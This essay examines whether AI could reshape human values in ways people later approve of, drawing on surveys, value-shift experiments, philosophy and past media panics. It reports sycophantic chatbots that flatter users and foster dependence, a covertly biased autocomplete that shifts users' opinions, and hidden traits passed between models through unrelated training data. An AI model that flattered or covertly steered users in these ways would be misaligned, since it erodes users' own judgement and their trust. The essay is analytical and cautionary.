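Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports a February survey in which 20% of adults under 30 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 2% of the oldest adults. For companionship, the shares were 7% and 1%. The gap may reflect a change between generations, or people under 30 may simply have more romantic troubles and career worries to ask about. If the second explanation is right, many will stop asking as they get older. A single survey cannot distinguish the two.

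The youngest of these teenagers were about ten when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they learned to read and write without it. Children born around 2018 are the first who could have had a chatbot throughout their schooling, and they will turn 18 in about 2036. If adults again consist of sixty equal one-year cohorts, people who finished school before ChatGPT will remain a majority until about 2052, and the last of them will turn 78 in about 2082. So for decades, children will be able to ask older relatives how people did their homework or got over a break-up before chatbots.

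Children could also ask a chatbot about life before 2022, since it has learned from far more accounts of that time than any grandparent could give. This might slow the shift in baselines for children who are curious, but a grandparent may bring up the subject without being asked.

No study can yet show whether attitudes that children form with an AI tutor or companion last into adulthood, because no one who has had one since early childhood is an adult yet. Kiley and Vaisey's results give some reason for concern, since many views seem to be settled by 18, before most surveys begin measuring them. They note that panels that follow adolescents are rare. To learn whether AI has an effect, researchers would have to interview the same children repeatedly, starting before they use it, ideally alongside similar children whose schools or families introduce it later. Results for middle age would not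 arrive until around 2060, when the AI tutors of the 2020s will be obsolete.

### Longer lives, copied minds and designed successors

Turnover makes entrenched values easier to remove, because their holders eventually die and cannot fully decide what the next generation will believe. In the Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill argues that AGI could remove both limits. If AGI led to very rapid technological progress, medicine might stop ageing. People might also copy their minds into computers, or train an AI to imitate them closely. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying himself in one of these ways in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies.

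Even if powerful people still chose to die, they could design their successors, most of whom would be AI systems. MacAskill thinks parents might eventually choose the preferences of their biological children as well. A dictator whose subjects were designed to approve of him would not need to spy on them. A free society could also lose this source of moral change. Moral progress, like science on Planck's account, may depend on people who form their views without too much direction from their elders. If well-meaning parents and companies all built the accepted morality of their day into the next generation, they would preserve its mistakes as well.

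Long life alone would not stop turnover. Suppose that in the earlier example nobody dies, but a new cohort still comes of age every year, and 30% of its members hold the old view. The newcomers eventually outnumber the original adults, and support still falls to 50%, though this takes 90 years instead of 36. Immortality would preserve the old majority only if births slowed greatly or the original adults kept power despite being outnumbered.

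The immortals would also have to keep their views. If 1% of them changed their minds for good every two years, more than three-quarters would have done so after 300 years. Nobody knows whether that rate would hold for people who lived so long, but a four-year panel is poor evidence that someone's values would stay the same for centuries. Copies of Stalin might also disagree with one another once they had different jobs and rivals, much as Hanson's long-lived firms changed their values.

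For MacAskill's argument to hold, the technology must exist, and the people or AI systems in charge must want to keep their values fixed and face little disruption from rebels, foreign rivals or new inventions. He thinks advanced AI could provide that stability by letting one power dominate the world or by making defence much easier than attack. He is not confident that this will happen, but thinks it is likely enough to take seriously. Designing successors may need the least new technology, since AI companies already train their models to express chosen values, though not yet reliably.

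### When a new AI model replaces an old one

AI companies replace their models far more often than societies replace their people. A change in opinion that would take 36 years through generational turnover among humans can happen overnight when a company replaces its model.

What the new model learns, however, looks more like inheritance, because some of it comes from earlier models. Some traits can pass on unnoticed. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model favour owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on the numbers. The second model also came to favour owls, even though the sequences never mentioned them. The effect disappeared when the two models were built on different base models, so it may keep traits within one company's line of products more than spread them across the industry.

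A company can also deliberately interrupt the inheritance by retraining a model to drop an opinion that all its predecessors expressed, whereas parents can only try to persuade their children. But the company decides which opinions to drop, and its staff may not recognise their own era's mistakes any better than parents do. To get the benefit that MacAskill sees in new generations, developers would need to train some models from scratch on varied human writing, with little direction about which moral conclusions to reach. Such models would be harder to sell and might express some repellent views, so companies have good commercial reasons not to release them.

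Retiring a model also does not destroy it, as long as the company keeps a copy. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained that they missed its personality, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. The enforced constitution that MacAskill imagines uses stored copies to prevent change, but stored copies could also help people notice change. Someone in 2060 could study how chatbots had changed by asking a 2025 model and a current one the same questions, if the company had kept the old model and would let her use it.

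## Values that approve of their own change

A change in values is self-endorsing if the people it has changed approve of it by their new values. Suppose that in 2060 a woman asks a chatbot from 2025 and one from 2060 how to console a bereaved friend. The old model suggests what she might write, and the new one offers to write to the friend every week on her behalf. She has to judge the answers by her own values, which she learned in a society that the newer models helped to shape, so she may well prefer the new model's answer.

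The argument that AI could cause such a change, and so remove the desire for a reversal, has four premises:

1. People judge values, including their own, by the values they hold at the time.
2. Culture that AI systems write, select and discuss alters those values.
3. People whose values have changed in this way tend to approve of the change.
4. People who approve of a change do not try to reverse it.

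Conclusion: nobody seeks a reversal, even if people who lived before the change would have been appalled by it.

### Sahoo's version and his proposal

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a short workshop paper, applies this argument to the cultural part of Kulveit and colleagues' case. People notice when they cannot find work or when their votes stop mattering. Cultural loss, however, is "self-concealing", because culture shapes the wants by which people would recognise it. Boycotts, public consultations and elections rely on somebody feeling that something is wrong. Sahoo concludes that societies should set rules and measures beforehand, while people can still judge the change by their earlier values.

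This result is partly built into his definition, which counts a change as memetic capture only when people can no longer recognise that AI has displaced them. The definition doesn't settle whether any real change would go that far. Many young Americans are angry about AI, so they have evidently noticed something.

Sahoo's main measure is an index that averages four numbers, each between 0 and 1:

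- the share of people's attention that goes to works made mainly by humans
- the share of decisions about what to show people that humans really control
- the share of social time that people spend with each other rather than with AI
- the variety of AI-made culture compared with the variety of human-made culture

If any of these fell by more than a set amount within a year, regulators would have to investigate, and the companies would have to justify their products. Citizens chosen by lot, with guaranteed places for minorities, would set the limits and issue binding statements of their community's values. New kinds of cultural AI would need approval before release. One assembly considering an AI companion might worry that lonely users would come to depend on it, while another might worry that young people would stop taking their troubles to older relatives.

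Unlike an opinion poll, the index can register a change that everybody likes. But the assemblies also decide how much each number counts. Suppose a country scores 0.8, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7, which average 0.7 if all four count equally. A later assembly that no longer minds software choosing what people watch might cut the weight of the second number to 0.1 and give the others 0.3 each. The index would rise to 0.76 although nothing else had changed. Sahoo wants the weights published, so a critic could recalculate the index with the old weights, but someone would have to care enough to do it.

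Sahoo also proves that a new kind of product causes no cultural loss while it awaits approval, because nobody can use it yet, which also means that it does no good. He acknowledges a harder problem, that an assembly may legitimately choose a change that the index counts as a loss. He thinks governments must respect such a choice while keeping the means to correct it later.

### How far a conversation can move someone's values

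Experiments give the second premise some support, though they cover minutes or weeks rather than generations. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas. Before advising on the second, three groups talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or advocating any values. A fourth group read a fixed, AI-written list of considerations.

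After talking with a chatbot, people gave personal interests more weight relative to duties to others than the fourth group did. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, a small to moderate effect. It had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

A chatbot instructed to persuade had a longer-lasting effect. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. The chatbot argued for leniency if a person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Two weeks later, the average rating had fallen from 7.5 to 6.8 where the chatbot had argued for leniency. Among the 26 people it had pushed towards strictness, the average had risen from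 3.2 to 4.7.

When people rate anything twice, extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the middle. The chatbot always pushed in that direction, so this design makes it hard to separate the chatbot's influence from the drift. The acts people discussed with a neutral chatbot already had average ratings near the middle, so they were a poor check on drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but I would want to see the result repeated with a chatbot that sometimes pushed ratings away from the middle.

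AI may change people's opinions even without a conversation. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public questions. Some used a tool that suggested how to finish their sentences and secretly favoured one side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that these users' opinions moved almost half a point towards the tool's side on a five-point scale. The opinions of those who accepted none of its suggestions moved too. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the researchers in one of the experiments had recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's opinion changed.

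These studies show that people's opinions can be changed, sometimes by AI systems that were not instructed to change them. But an opinion on the death penalty is much narrower than a whole system of values, and none of the studies shows that ordinary use of AI changes values permanently.

### Whether users approve or regret it

Asking users whether AI influenced them is a poor way to find out. About three-quarters of people who used the biased writing tool called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". In Rahman and colleagues' study, people's opinions of a chatbot did not predict how much their values changed. Participants in Teng and colleagues' study found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one. The researchers infer that people were unaware of the influence, though some may have noticed it and not minded.

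People also like being told they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested advice about conflicts with other people. In one scenario, people rated how far they were in the right at about 3.5 on average after ordinary advice and 5.5 after flattering advice. Their willingness to repair the relationship fell from 5.1 to 3.8. They trusted the flattering system more and were more inclined to use it again.

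The largest study of actual conversations comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for cases where the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's judgement of right and wrong, or lead the user to act against their own values. They also looked for signs that this had happened, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message Claude had written.

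| What may have gone wrong | Severe risk, per 100,000 conversations | Signs that it happened, per 100,000 | User ratings when there were such signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 76 | 48 | Above average |
| Someone else's value judgements | 48 | None found | Below average |
| Actions against one's own values | 17 | 18 | Below average |

The second column can exceed the first because it includes cases where the risk was only moderate. The ratings come from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In that set, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems received better ratings than average.

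People do regret some uses of AI. Users who had sent Claude's words to a partner or relative wrote things like "it wasn't me". But most of those who had taken up conspiracy theories kept believing them and rated the conversations well. This roughly fits the argument, since the first group could still judge the message by their old values, while the second had lost the beliefs that would have exposed the mistake.

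The low ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because an expression of regret was often what counted as a sign in the first place. The researchers would find no cases for value judgements if such changes never happened, but also if they happened and everyone was pleased. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects harm only when a user recognises it within the same conversation. To identify someone who is happy with their changed values, researchers would need to know what that person valued a year earlier.

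People can also regret something for decades without undoing it. In a 2002 survey of smokers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, about nine in ten said they would not have started if they could live their lives over.

### What unchanged values can still judge

The first premise is true but proves little on its own, because people hold many values and rarely change them all at once. Someone who has come to enjoy an AI companion may still care about her sister and notice that she has stopped calling her. In Teng's study, participants' ratings of how wrong an act was changed much more consistently than their views on how severely to punish it.

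Some evidence points the other way. Rahman's participants shifted across all four broad groups of values that the questionnaire measures. This is partly arithmetic, because the study treats each value's importance as relative to the others, so if one rises, some must fall.

Piecemeal change also offers less protection over a long period. Suppose a man has five deep values and replaces one each decade, always with something he approves of based on the other four. After fifty years he has none of his original values, though he never disapproved of a step. Judging each change by his remaining values ruled out sudden jumps and steps that conflicted with most of those values, but nothing ensured that he would have approved of the final result when he was young.

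Other people can object even if he doesn't. Members of an enclave can compare their neighbours' values with their own, and older people may remember when their own values were common, unless each generation treats what it grew up with as normal. If AI systems pushed their users in different directions, those users could also criticise each other. But the chatbots from three rival companies moved Rahman's participants in nearly the same direction, so this safeguard looks weaker than you would expect from the number of products.

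The fourth premise is too strong. A reversal needs enough people who want it, and a stubborn minority can still want it when most people approve of the change, like the families who kept religion going in Albania. People also give up things they never disapproved of, as parents did when they stopped choosing the name Tricia. The argument is more convincing if it concludes only that approval makes a deliberate reversal less likely and slower to start.

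### Why approval can mislead

Jon Elster examined changes of this kind in *Sour Grapes* (1983), calling the results adaptive preferences. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour, and it is content without them only because it could not have them. A widower whose friends have moved away may likewise decide that he prefers talking to a chatbot. One way to test whether his preference is adaptive is to give him company again. If he soon prefers the company, his earlier contentment was a poor reason for leaving him with the chatbot.

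Harry Frankfurt wrote in 1971 about the desires people have about their own desires. He contrasted two drug addicts who both crave the drug. One wishes he did not, and the other is glad to be an addict. The distinction explains how someone can use a flattering chatbot every evening and still want to prefer honest friends. It is less helpful when people's desires and their feelings about those desires change together, because they then, like the willing addict, see nothing to object to.

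L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) imagines someone who gets the chance to become a vampire. Her friends who accepted all say it is wonderful, but they are judging by a vampire's tastes, as she would afterwards. She cannot know beforehand what it would be like. This weakens the case against the converts' view as much as the case for it, because converts may be biased, but people who refuse the change judge it without knowing what it is like.

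### The rejection of slavery

The hardest objection is that people today also approve of the changes that shaped their values. Nearly everyone now thinks slavery is a terrible wrong, and they learned to think so in societies that had abolished it. A Virginia planter in 1780 might have said that descendants who rejected slavery had been corrupted too thoroughly to notice. Later approval therefore doesn't show whether a change was progress or manipulation, because people would approve of values instilled by thorough indoctrination just as they now approve of the rejection of slavery.

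Later approval of a change therefore doesn't show whether the change was good or bad. Sahoo's argument shows at most that nobody is entitled to complain about the change, even if it was bad.

One reply is that the process matters. British abolitionists published evidence, collected hundreds of thousands of signatures and circulated the testimony of formerly enslaved people such as Olaudah Equiano. Their opponents could answer in print. An AI system that alters opinions by finishing people's sentences does so less openly. The planter's society also included enslaved people, many of whom wanted abolition long before it came, so it did not have to create its own supporters.

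But the history involved force as well as debate. Enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom by revolt, and ending slavery in the United States took a civil war. If values were legitimate only when produced by argument alone, hardly any would qualify, including the ones people would use to criticise AI.

### Three ways to judge how a change came about

Bernard Williams proposed a more forgiving standard, based on whether people would keep a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. Suppose a servant believes that her master deserves obedience, then learns that his family designed her schooling to make her believe it. If she would then give up the belief, her earlier acceptance never justified his power. The rejection of slavery passes this test, because people can learn about the wars and mixed motives that helped bring it about and still reject slavery for its cruelty.

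Experiments have tried something similar. Scientific American reports that telling people about the writing tool's bias, before or after they used it, did not stop their opinions from shifting. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports more encouraging results from three experiments on sorting items into categories, in which warned participants copied fewer of the AI's mistakes. In one of the three, the warning helped only when people later decided alone, not while they were using the AI. Sorting tasks like these have right answers that people can check, unlike questions about the death penalty.

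An opinion that persists after a warning has not necessarily passed Williams's test. The tool's suggestions included real arguments, and some people may have kept their new view because they found one convincing. Others may never have realised that their view had changed. A better experiment would show people what they had said weeks before, tell them which view the tool's suggestions had favoured, and let them reconsider.

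Williams's question is no help with someone whose values include keeping those values. MacAskill's Forethought essay discusses future technology that might let people edit their own preferences. A zealot could choose to be certain of a religion whatever the evidence, or choose both to obey a teacher and to want to go on obeying. Explaining to him where these convictions came from would not change them, and he might even be proud of their origin.

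A second standard is whether people could see alternatives and take them up. An Amish teenager has seen how her non-Amish neighbours live before she decides on baptism, though she would lose a great deal by leaving. A child whose tutor, companion and storyteller all run on one company's model might have seen much less. Nobody has had a neutral upbringing, and few parents would want to present slavery as an open question, so the standard cannot require neutrality, but it can require that adults are free to meet people who live differently, read what they say and join them without ruin. Unlike Williams's question, this standard sets conditions that regulators can check.

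The third standard is whether anyone profited from the change. A company gains if its users come to value what it sells, and the people who received flattering advice were more willing to return for more. Profit is a good reason to examine a change more closely, but it should not settle the matter. Soap and toothpaste companies made money by persuading people to wash and brush their teeth, and people were right to adopt both habits. Planters made money from the old view of slavery, so this standard counts against some existing values as well as new ones.

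Of the three, I would rely most on the availability of alternatives. It does not depend on what people whose values have changed say about themselves, and they would still have other options if they changed their minds.

### Whether to bind the people who come after

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined a young Russian nobleman who will one day inherit large estates. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her. In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she may reasonably feel that the middle-aged man cannot release her from a promise she made to the young man.

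Sahoo's wish to set rules beforehand applies a similar idea to a whole society. But the nobleman gives away his own land, while voters who fixed a rule today would mainly restrict people who never agreed to it. The voters might also be wrong. The US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and ruled out any amendment to that clause until then. But West Germany's 1949 constitution put human dignity and the basic principles of democracy beyond amendment, and few Germans today resent it.

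Leaving later generations free to choose is not neutral if companies are shaping what those generations will want. Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every law should expire after 19 years, so that the dead would not govern the living. His proposal would work less well if people had learned their politics from an AI product whose makers wanted a particular law to expire.

The case for binding people is strongest when a rule protects their ability to choose and weakest when it dictates what they value. For example, a law could require schools to teach some writing and argument without AI, but not tell adults they should prefer working that way. A government could also ask citizens now which changes they would regard as losses, and why, and have a later assembly read their answers before relaxing the rules. The later citizens might find the answers outdated and relax the rules anyway.

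Such a law could expire after thirty years unless voters renewed it. If one-sixtieth of the adult population is replaced each year, half of the voters deciding on renewal would have come of age before the law was passed. These older voters could tell the younger ones what they remembered, and learn from them what they had failed to imagine.

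## Earlier predictions that new media would ruin culture

A law that makes schools teach writing without AI would waste pupils' time if AI did no lasting harm to culture. Many earlier alarms about new media now look silly. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Orben points out in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) that many parents today would be delighted if radio plays replaced their children's phones.

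A sceptic can turn this history into an argument:

1. Each major new medium led people to forecast permanent cultural decline.
2. Nearly all of those forecasts failed.
3. Forecasts about AI resemble them.

Conclusion: forecasts that AI will permanently damage culture will probably fail too.

*Avoiding Irrelevance*, a paper on psychologists' fear of technology, claims that early concerns about a technology prove exaggerated and then inaccurate once most people use it. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) suggests that some worries about AI may fade with familiarity, as worries about early portable cameras did.

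### Six forecasts and what happened

The table scores six well-known warnings. One is Preston's, and the others come from the philosopher Plato, the German abbot Johannes Trithemius, the bandleader John Philip Sousa, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham and the media critic Neil Postman.

| Author and date | Claim | What happened | Later reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plato, about 370 BC | Writing will make people neglect their memories | Scholars trained their memories for many more centuries, but few people do now | Not generally, though anyone can learn the techniques |
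| Trithemius, 1492 | Printed books will soon perish, so monks must keep copying by hand | Many early printed books survive, but printers replaced copyists | No, except for a few religious texts |
| Sousa, 1906 | Amateur musicians will disappear entirely | Piano sales collapsed, but about one American adult in nine plays an instrument | In part |
| Preston, 1941 | Crime dramas are addicting children and harming their health | Worry about radio faded after television arrived | Children moved on to television |
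| Wertham, 1954 | Comics contribute to delinquency | His evidence proved unreliable, but censorship ruined several kinds of comic | Yes, publishers had dropped the rules by 2011 |
| Postman, 1985 | Television is turning public debate into entertainment | Television news gave candidates much less time to speak | In part, through long podcast interviews |

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about an Egyptian king who predicts that writing will make learners forgetful "because they will not practice their memory" (Perseus Digital Library translation). This was mostly wrong for many centuries. Roman orators and medieval scholars could write, yet they trained their memories by picturing what they wanted to remember in the rooms of a familiar building. The habit faded only after printing had made books cheap.

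The technique survives because Roman authors wrote it down. In 2017, Martin Dresler and colleagues reported that volunteers who practised it for half an hour a day over six weeks more than doubled the number of words they could recall from a list of 72.

Trithemius believed that words on parchment would last a thousand years, while printed books would soon vanish because they were made of paper. He nevertheless considered printing divinely inspired on balance, according to Brann's *A Monastic Dilemma Posed by the Invention of Printing*. History of Information's *Trithemius Favors Vellum over Paper for Long Term Information Storage* reports that he used printing to enlarge his abbey's library and that his own treatise appeared in print in 1494. Dozens of the Bibles that Gutenberg printed in the 1450s survive, many of them on paper. Much nineteenth-century paper does crumble, but that kind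 of paper did not exist in Trithemius's time. Hand-copying died out as an ordinary way of making books, although Jewish scribes still write Torah scrolls on parchment because religious law requires it.

### Parlour music after the phonograph

Sousa (1906), in *The Menace of Mechanical Music*, predicted that children who could hear music at home without practising would lose interest in practice. Families would stop buying instruments, teachers would lose their pupils, and it would be "simply a question of time when the amateur disappears entirely". Sousa admitted that he also had money at stake, because composers earned nothing from recordings of their work. Warfield (2009), in *John Philip Sousa and “The Menace of Mechanical Music”*, treats the article as part of a campaign for copyright reform. Congress gave composers a royalty on recordings in 1909.

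American sales of new pianos peaked that year at more than 364,000 and had fallen to about 35,000 a year by 2015, according to Northern Public Radio's *Number Of Piano Stores, New Pianos Sold Declines In U.S* (2015). Since the population more than tripled in that time, sales per person fell by about 97%. Radio probably contributed. A 1929 article, *Musical Instruments Displaced*, cites census figures showing a 29% drop in piano production as radio spread. But playing has declined less than these sales, because many learners now buy a used piano or an electronic keyboard.

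Amateurs have not disappeared. The National Endowment for the Arts' *Who Is Personally Creating or Performing Art?* (2024) reports that 11% of American adults, or about 28 million people, played an instrument in the year to July 2022, and that 20% sang. The endowment's *Quick Study* (2023) reports that the share who played had risen since 2017, while the share who sang had fallen. No comparable survey exists from 1906, so nobody knows how much more common playing was then.

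Sousa also thought that students could learn only from a "living, breathing example". But the jazz musician Bix Beiderbecke taught himself the cornet largely by playing along with records, and many guitarists have since learned the same way. *The Amateur in the Age of Mechanical Music* (Katz, 2012) discusses kinds of amateur music-making that depend on recording technology, such as karaoke.

Recorded music mainly took away the need to play. A family that wanted music on a Sunday evening in 1880 had to make it, whereas families can now turn on a speaker. Any family with a guitar could revive the custom next Sunday, but most are content to listen.

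### A false alarm that damaged comics

In his 1954 book *Seduction of the Innocent*, Wertham used his own case studies to argue that comics contributed to delinquency. Carol Tilley, a library scholar, later compared the book with his archives. University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW! Library prof bops doc who K.O.’d comic book industry* reports her finding that he had changed children's ages, distorted what they said and left out other possible causes of their behaviour. SF Encyclopedia's *Wertham, Fredric* quotes her 2012 article, in which she accuses him of both overstating and fabricating evidence.

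The alarm over comics in the 1950s did more demonstrable damage to culture than the comics did. The US Senate held televised hearings on comics in 1954, and publishers tried to protect themselves by adopting a strict code. The code all but destroyed horror, crime and adventure comics, according to *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (2013) from CBLDF, a group that defends comics against censorship. Publishers gradually loosened and abandoned the code, and horror comics became popular again.

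### What television changed

Television offers a better test because it reached American cities at different times. The government stopped licensing new stations between 1948 and 1952, so some cities got television years later than others. In a 2008 study, the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used these delays to estimate television's effect on test scores. Children who had television before starting school scored no worse as teenagers than those whose cities got it later, and perhaps slightly better.

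In an earlier study using the same kind of comparison, Gentzkow estimated that television caused between a quarter and a half of the fall in American voter turnout since the 1950s, mainly because people switched to it from newspapers and radio, which covered more politics. In 2020 turnout was the highest in more than a century, so other influences have more than offset television's effect.

These results give some support to Postman's *Amusing Ourselves to Death*. He described how in 1854 a crowd in Illinois heard Stephen Douglas speak for three hours, went home for dinner, and came back for Abraham Lincoln's reply. He argued that television had made such patience rare by presenting politics, news and religion as entertainment. Daniel Hallin, a communication researcher, found that the average uninterrupted clip of a presidential candidate on the evening news shrank from 43 seconds in 1968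 to 9 seconds in 1988. But Americans already watched a lot of television in 1968, so the medium alone does not explain the change. In 2024 Donald Trump talked to the podcaster Joe Rogan for nearly three hours, which shows that long political conversations can find an audience again, though it does not show that they are more serious.

Television may also have kept people at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam reported in The American Prospect that between 1965 and 1985 the time Americans spent on informal socialising fell by perhaps a quarter, and on clubs by about half. He blamed television, but national totals cannot separate its effect from the effects of everything else that changed in those years.

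Reading for pleasure has declined in the United States, but the cause is less clear. Bone, Bu and colleagues (2025) analysed diaries in which 236,270 Americans aged 15 and over recorded what they did on one day between 2003 and 2023. The share who read for pleasure that day fell from 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023, even though the survey counted audiobooks and e-readers. Those who did read spent 97 minutes on it in 2023, up from 83 in 2003. By 2023, people with a postgraduate degree were 2.8 times as likely to read as those who had not gone beyond high school.

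Bone and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reading for pleasure has been declining since the 1940s, but they did not test whether television or phones displaced reading. The decline has not reversed, although libraries are full and most adults can read.

### Why the same panic keeps returning

Orben traces these alarms through a cycle with four stages:

1. A technology spreads quickly and people begin to worry about it, especially for their children. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. Many people assume that the technology affects everyone in the same way and that society can do little to control it.
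2. Politicians win attention by opposing the technology, then ask scientists to find out what should be done.
3. Scientists lack a shared theory of how media affect people, so they start again with crude questions, such as whether smartphones make children depressed. Only later do they ask which children, doing what.
4. A newer technology arrives before they have useful answers, and the public, the politicians and the funding move on to it.

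Orben compares psychologists to Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder uphill for ever, because researchers have asked much the same questions about successive media but seldom built on the earlier answers. In 1941, for example, a researcher asked whether radio affected children of different ages differently.

This account weakens the case for dismissing such worries as well as the case for alarm. In Orben's view, public concern about radio, comics and television faded because people found something newer to worry about, not because evidence settled the question. The end of a panic is therefore poor evidence that the worry was unfounded. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to think it corrupts the young. They may have learned that it is harmless, or may no longer notice what it changed.

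Orben also draws on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, society has adapted to it so thoroughly that controlling it is slow and expensive. Orben therefore recommends acting early on incomplete evidence, monitoring the results and preferring technologies that are easy to correct.

### How many of the forecasts really failed

Only some of the six warnings predicted permanent cultural decline. Preston and Wertham described harm to children that parents or legislators might prevent, and Trithemius worried about one craft and the durability of paper. Plato's, Sousa's and Postman's warnings are the most like the claim about AI, and none of them was entirely wrong. New media also attract extravagant hopes, as the internet did.

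As the forecasters predicted, most people stopped training their memories, and most families stopped making their own music in the evening. The forecasters' larger mistake was overestimating how much later generations would mind, since people tend to judge such losses by the values they grew up with. A sceptic can fairly reply that a loss nobody minds is not a disaster, but that doesn't show the forecast was wrong about what would be lost.

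Correct forecasts are also easy to overlook. In 1930 the American Federation of Musicians paid for newspaper advertisements warning that recorded soundtracks would replace cinema orchestras. Within a few years soundtracks had replaced them, and thousands of musicians had lost their jobs. Few people cite this warning now, because few expect to find an orchestra in a cinema and because Preston's radio addicts make a better story. Vague forecasts are easier to keep believing, because almost nothing could prove them wrong. People who believe Postman, for example, can always find a foolish programme to cite as evidence.

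### Whether AI is another new medium

Printing presses and radios carried what people had made, whereas AI also makes things, selects them and replies. Plato's Socrates complained that a written text can only repeat itself when questioned. That complaint does not apply to a chatbot, which can answer. But King Thamus's fear, in the same dialogue, that people who relied on writing would stop exercising their memory still applies to people who rely on chatbots.

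A sceptic can say that every medium seemed fundamentally different when it was new. In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg, who directed the Child Study Association of America, observed that films, telephones and cheap paperbacks had all alarmed parents before radio did. Despite knowing about these false alarms, she thought radio was worse, because "no locks will keep this intruder out".

Gruenberg was right that radio was new in an important way, and Sousa was right about recordings too. But a new feature makes a medium more dangerous only if it removes the reasons earlier forecasts failed. Sousa's forecast failed partly because musicians could learn from records, and people can also learn from AI. It also failed because people still had to write and perform music, and AI could remove that need. The sceptic's comparison is therefore good when AI teaches people, but weaker when it replaces them.

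### How much the track record should count

Laplace's rule of succession is a crude way to turn a short track record into a probability. If something happened in s of n past cases, the rule estimates its chance in the next case as (s + 1)/(n + 2).

None of the six cases clearly produced a loss that many people later wanted to undo and could not, so the rule gives a probability of 1/8, or about 13%, that AI will produce one. But in three of the cases (trained memory, hand-copying and home music), a common practice became rare and has not become common again. For a loss of that kind, the rule gives 4/8, or 50%. Six more cases with the same results would lower the first estimate to 7% and leave the second at 50%.

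Neither figure is a serious forecast, because the six cases are famous ones rather than a random sample, and AI may not belong with them. They show that the answer depends on what counts as failure. People raise an alarm about almost every new medium, so the alarm about AI is very weak evidence by itself that it will ruin culture. Experiments on AI's effects and arguments about how those effects might become permanent deserve more weight.

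This history is therefore a strong reason to doubt confident predictions that AI will leave people unable to recover something they badly want, though it doesn't rule out the possibility. It gives much less reason to doubt the more modest forecast that AI will turn practices such as writing one's own letters into hobbies for a minority, as recordings did to playing the piano at home, and that most people will not mind.
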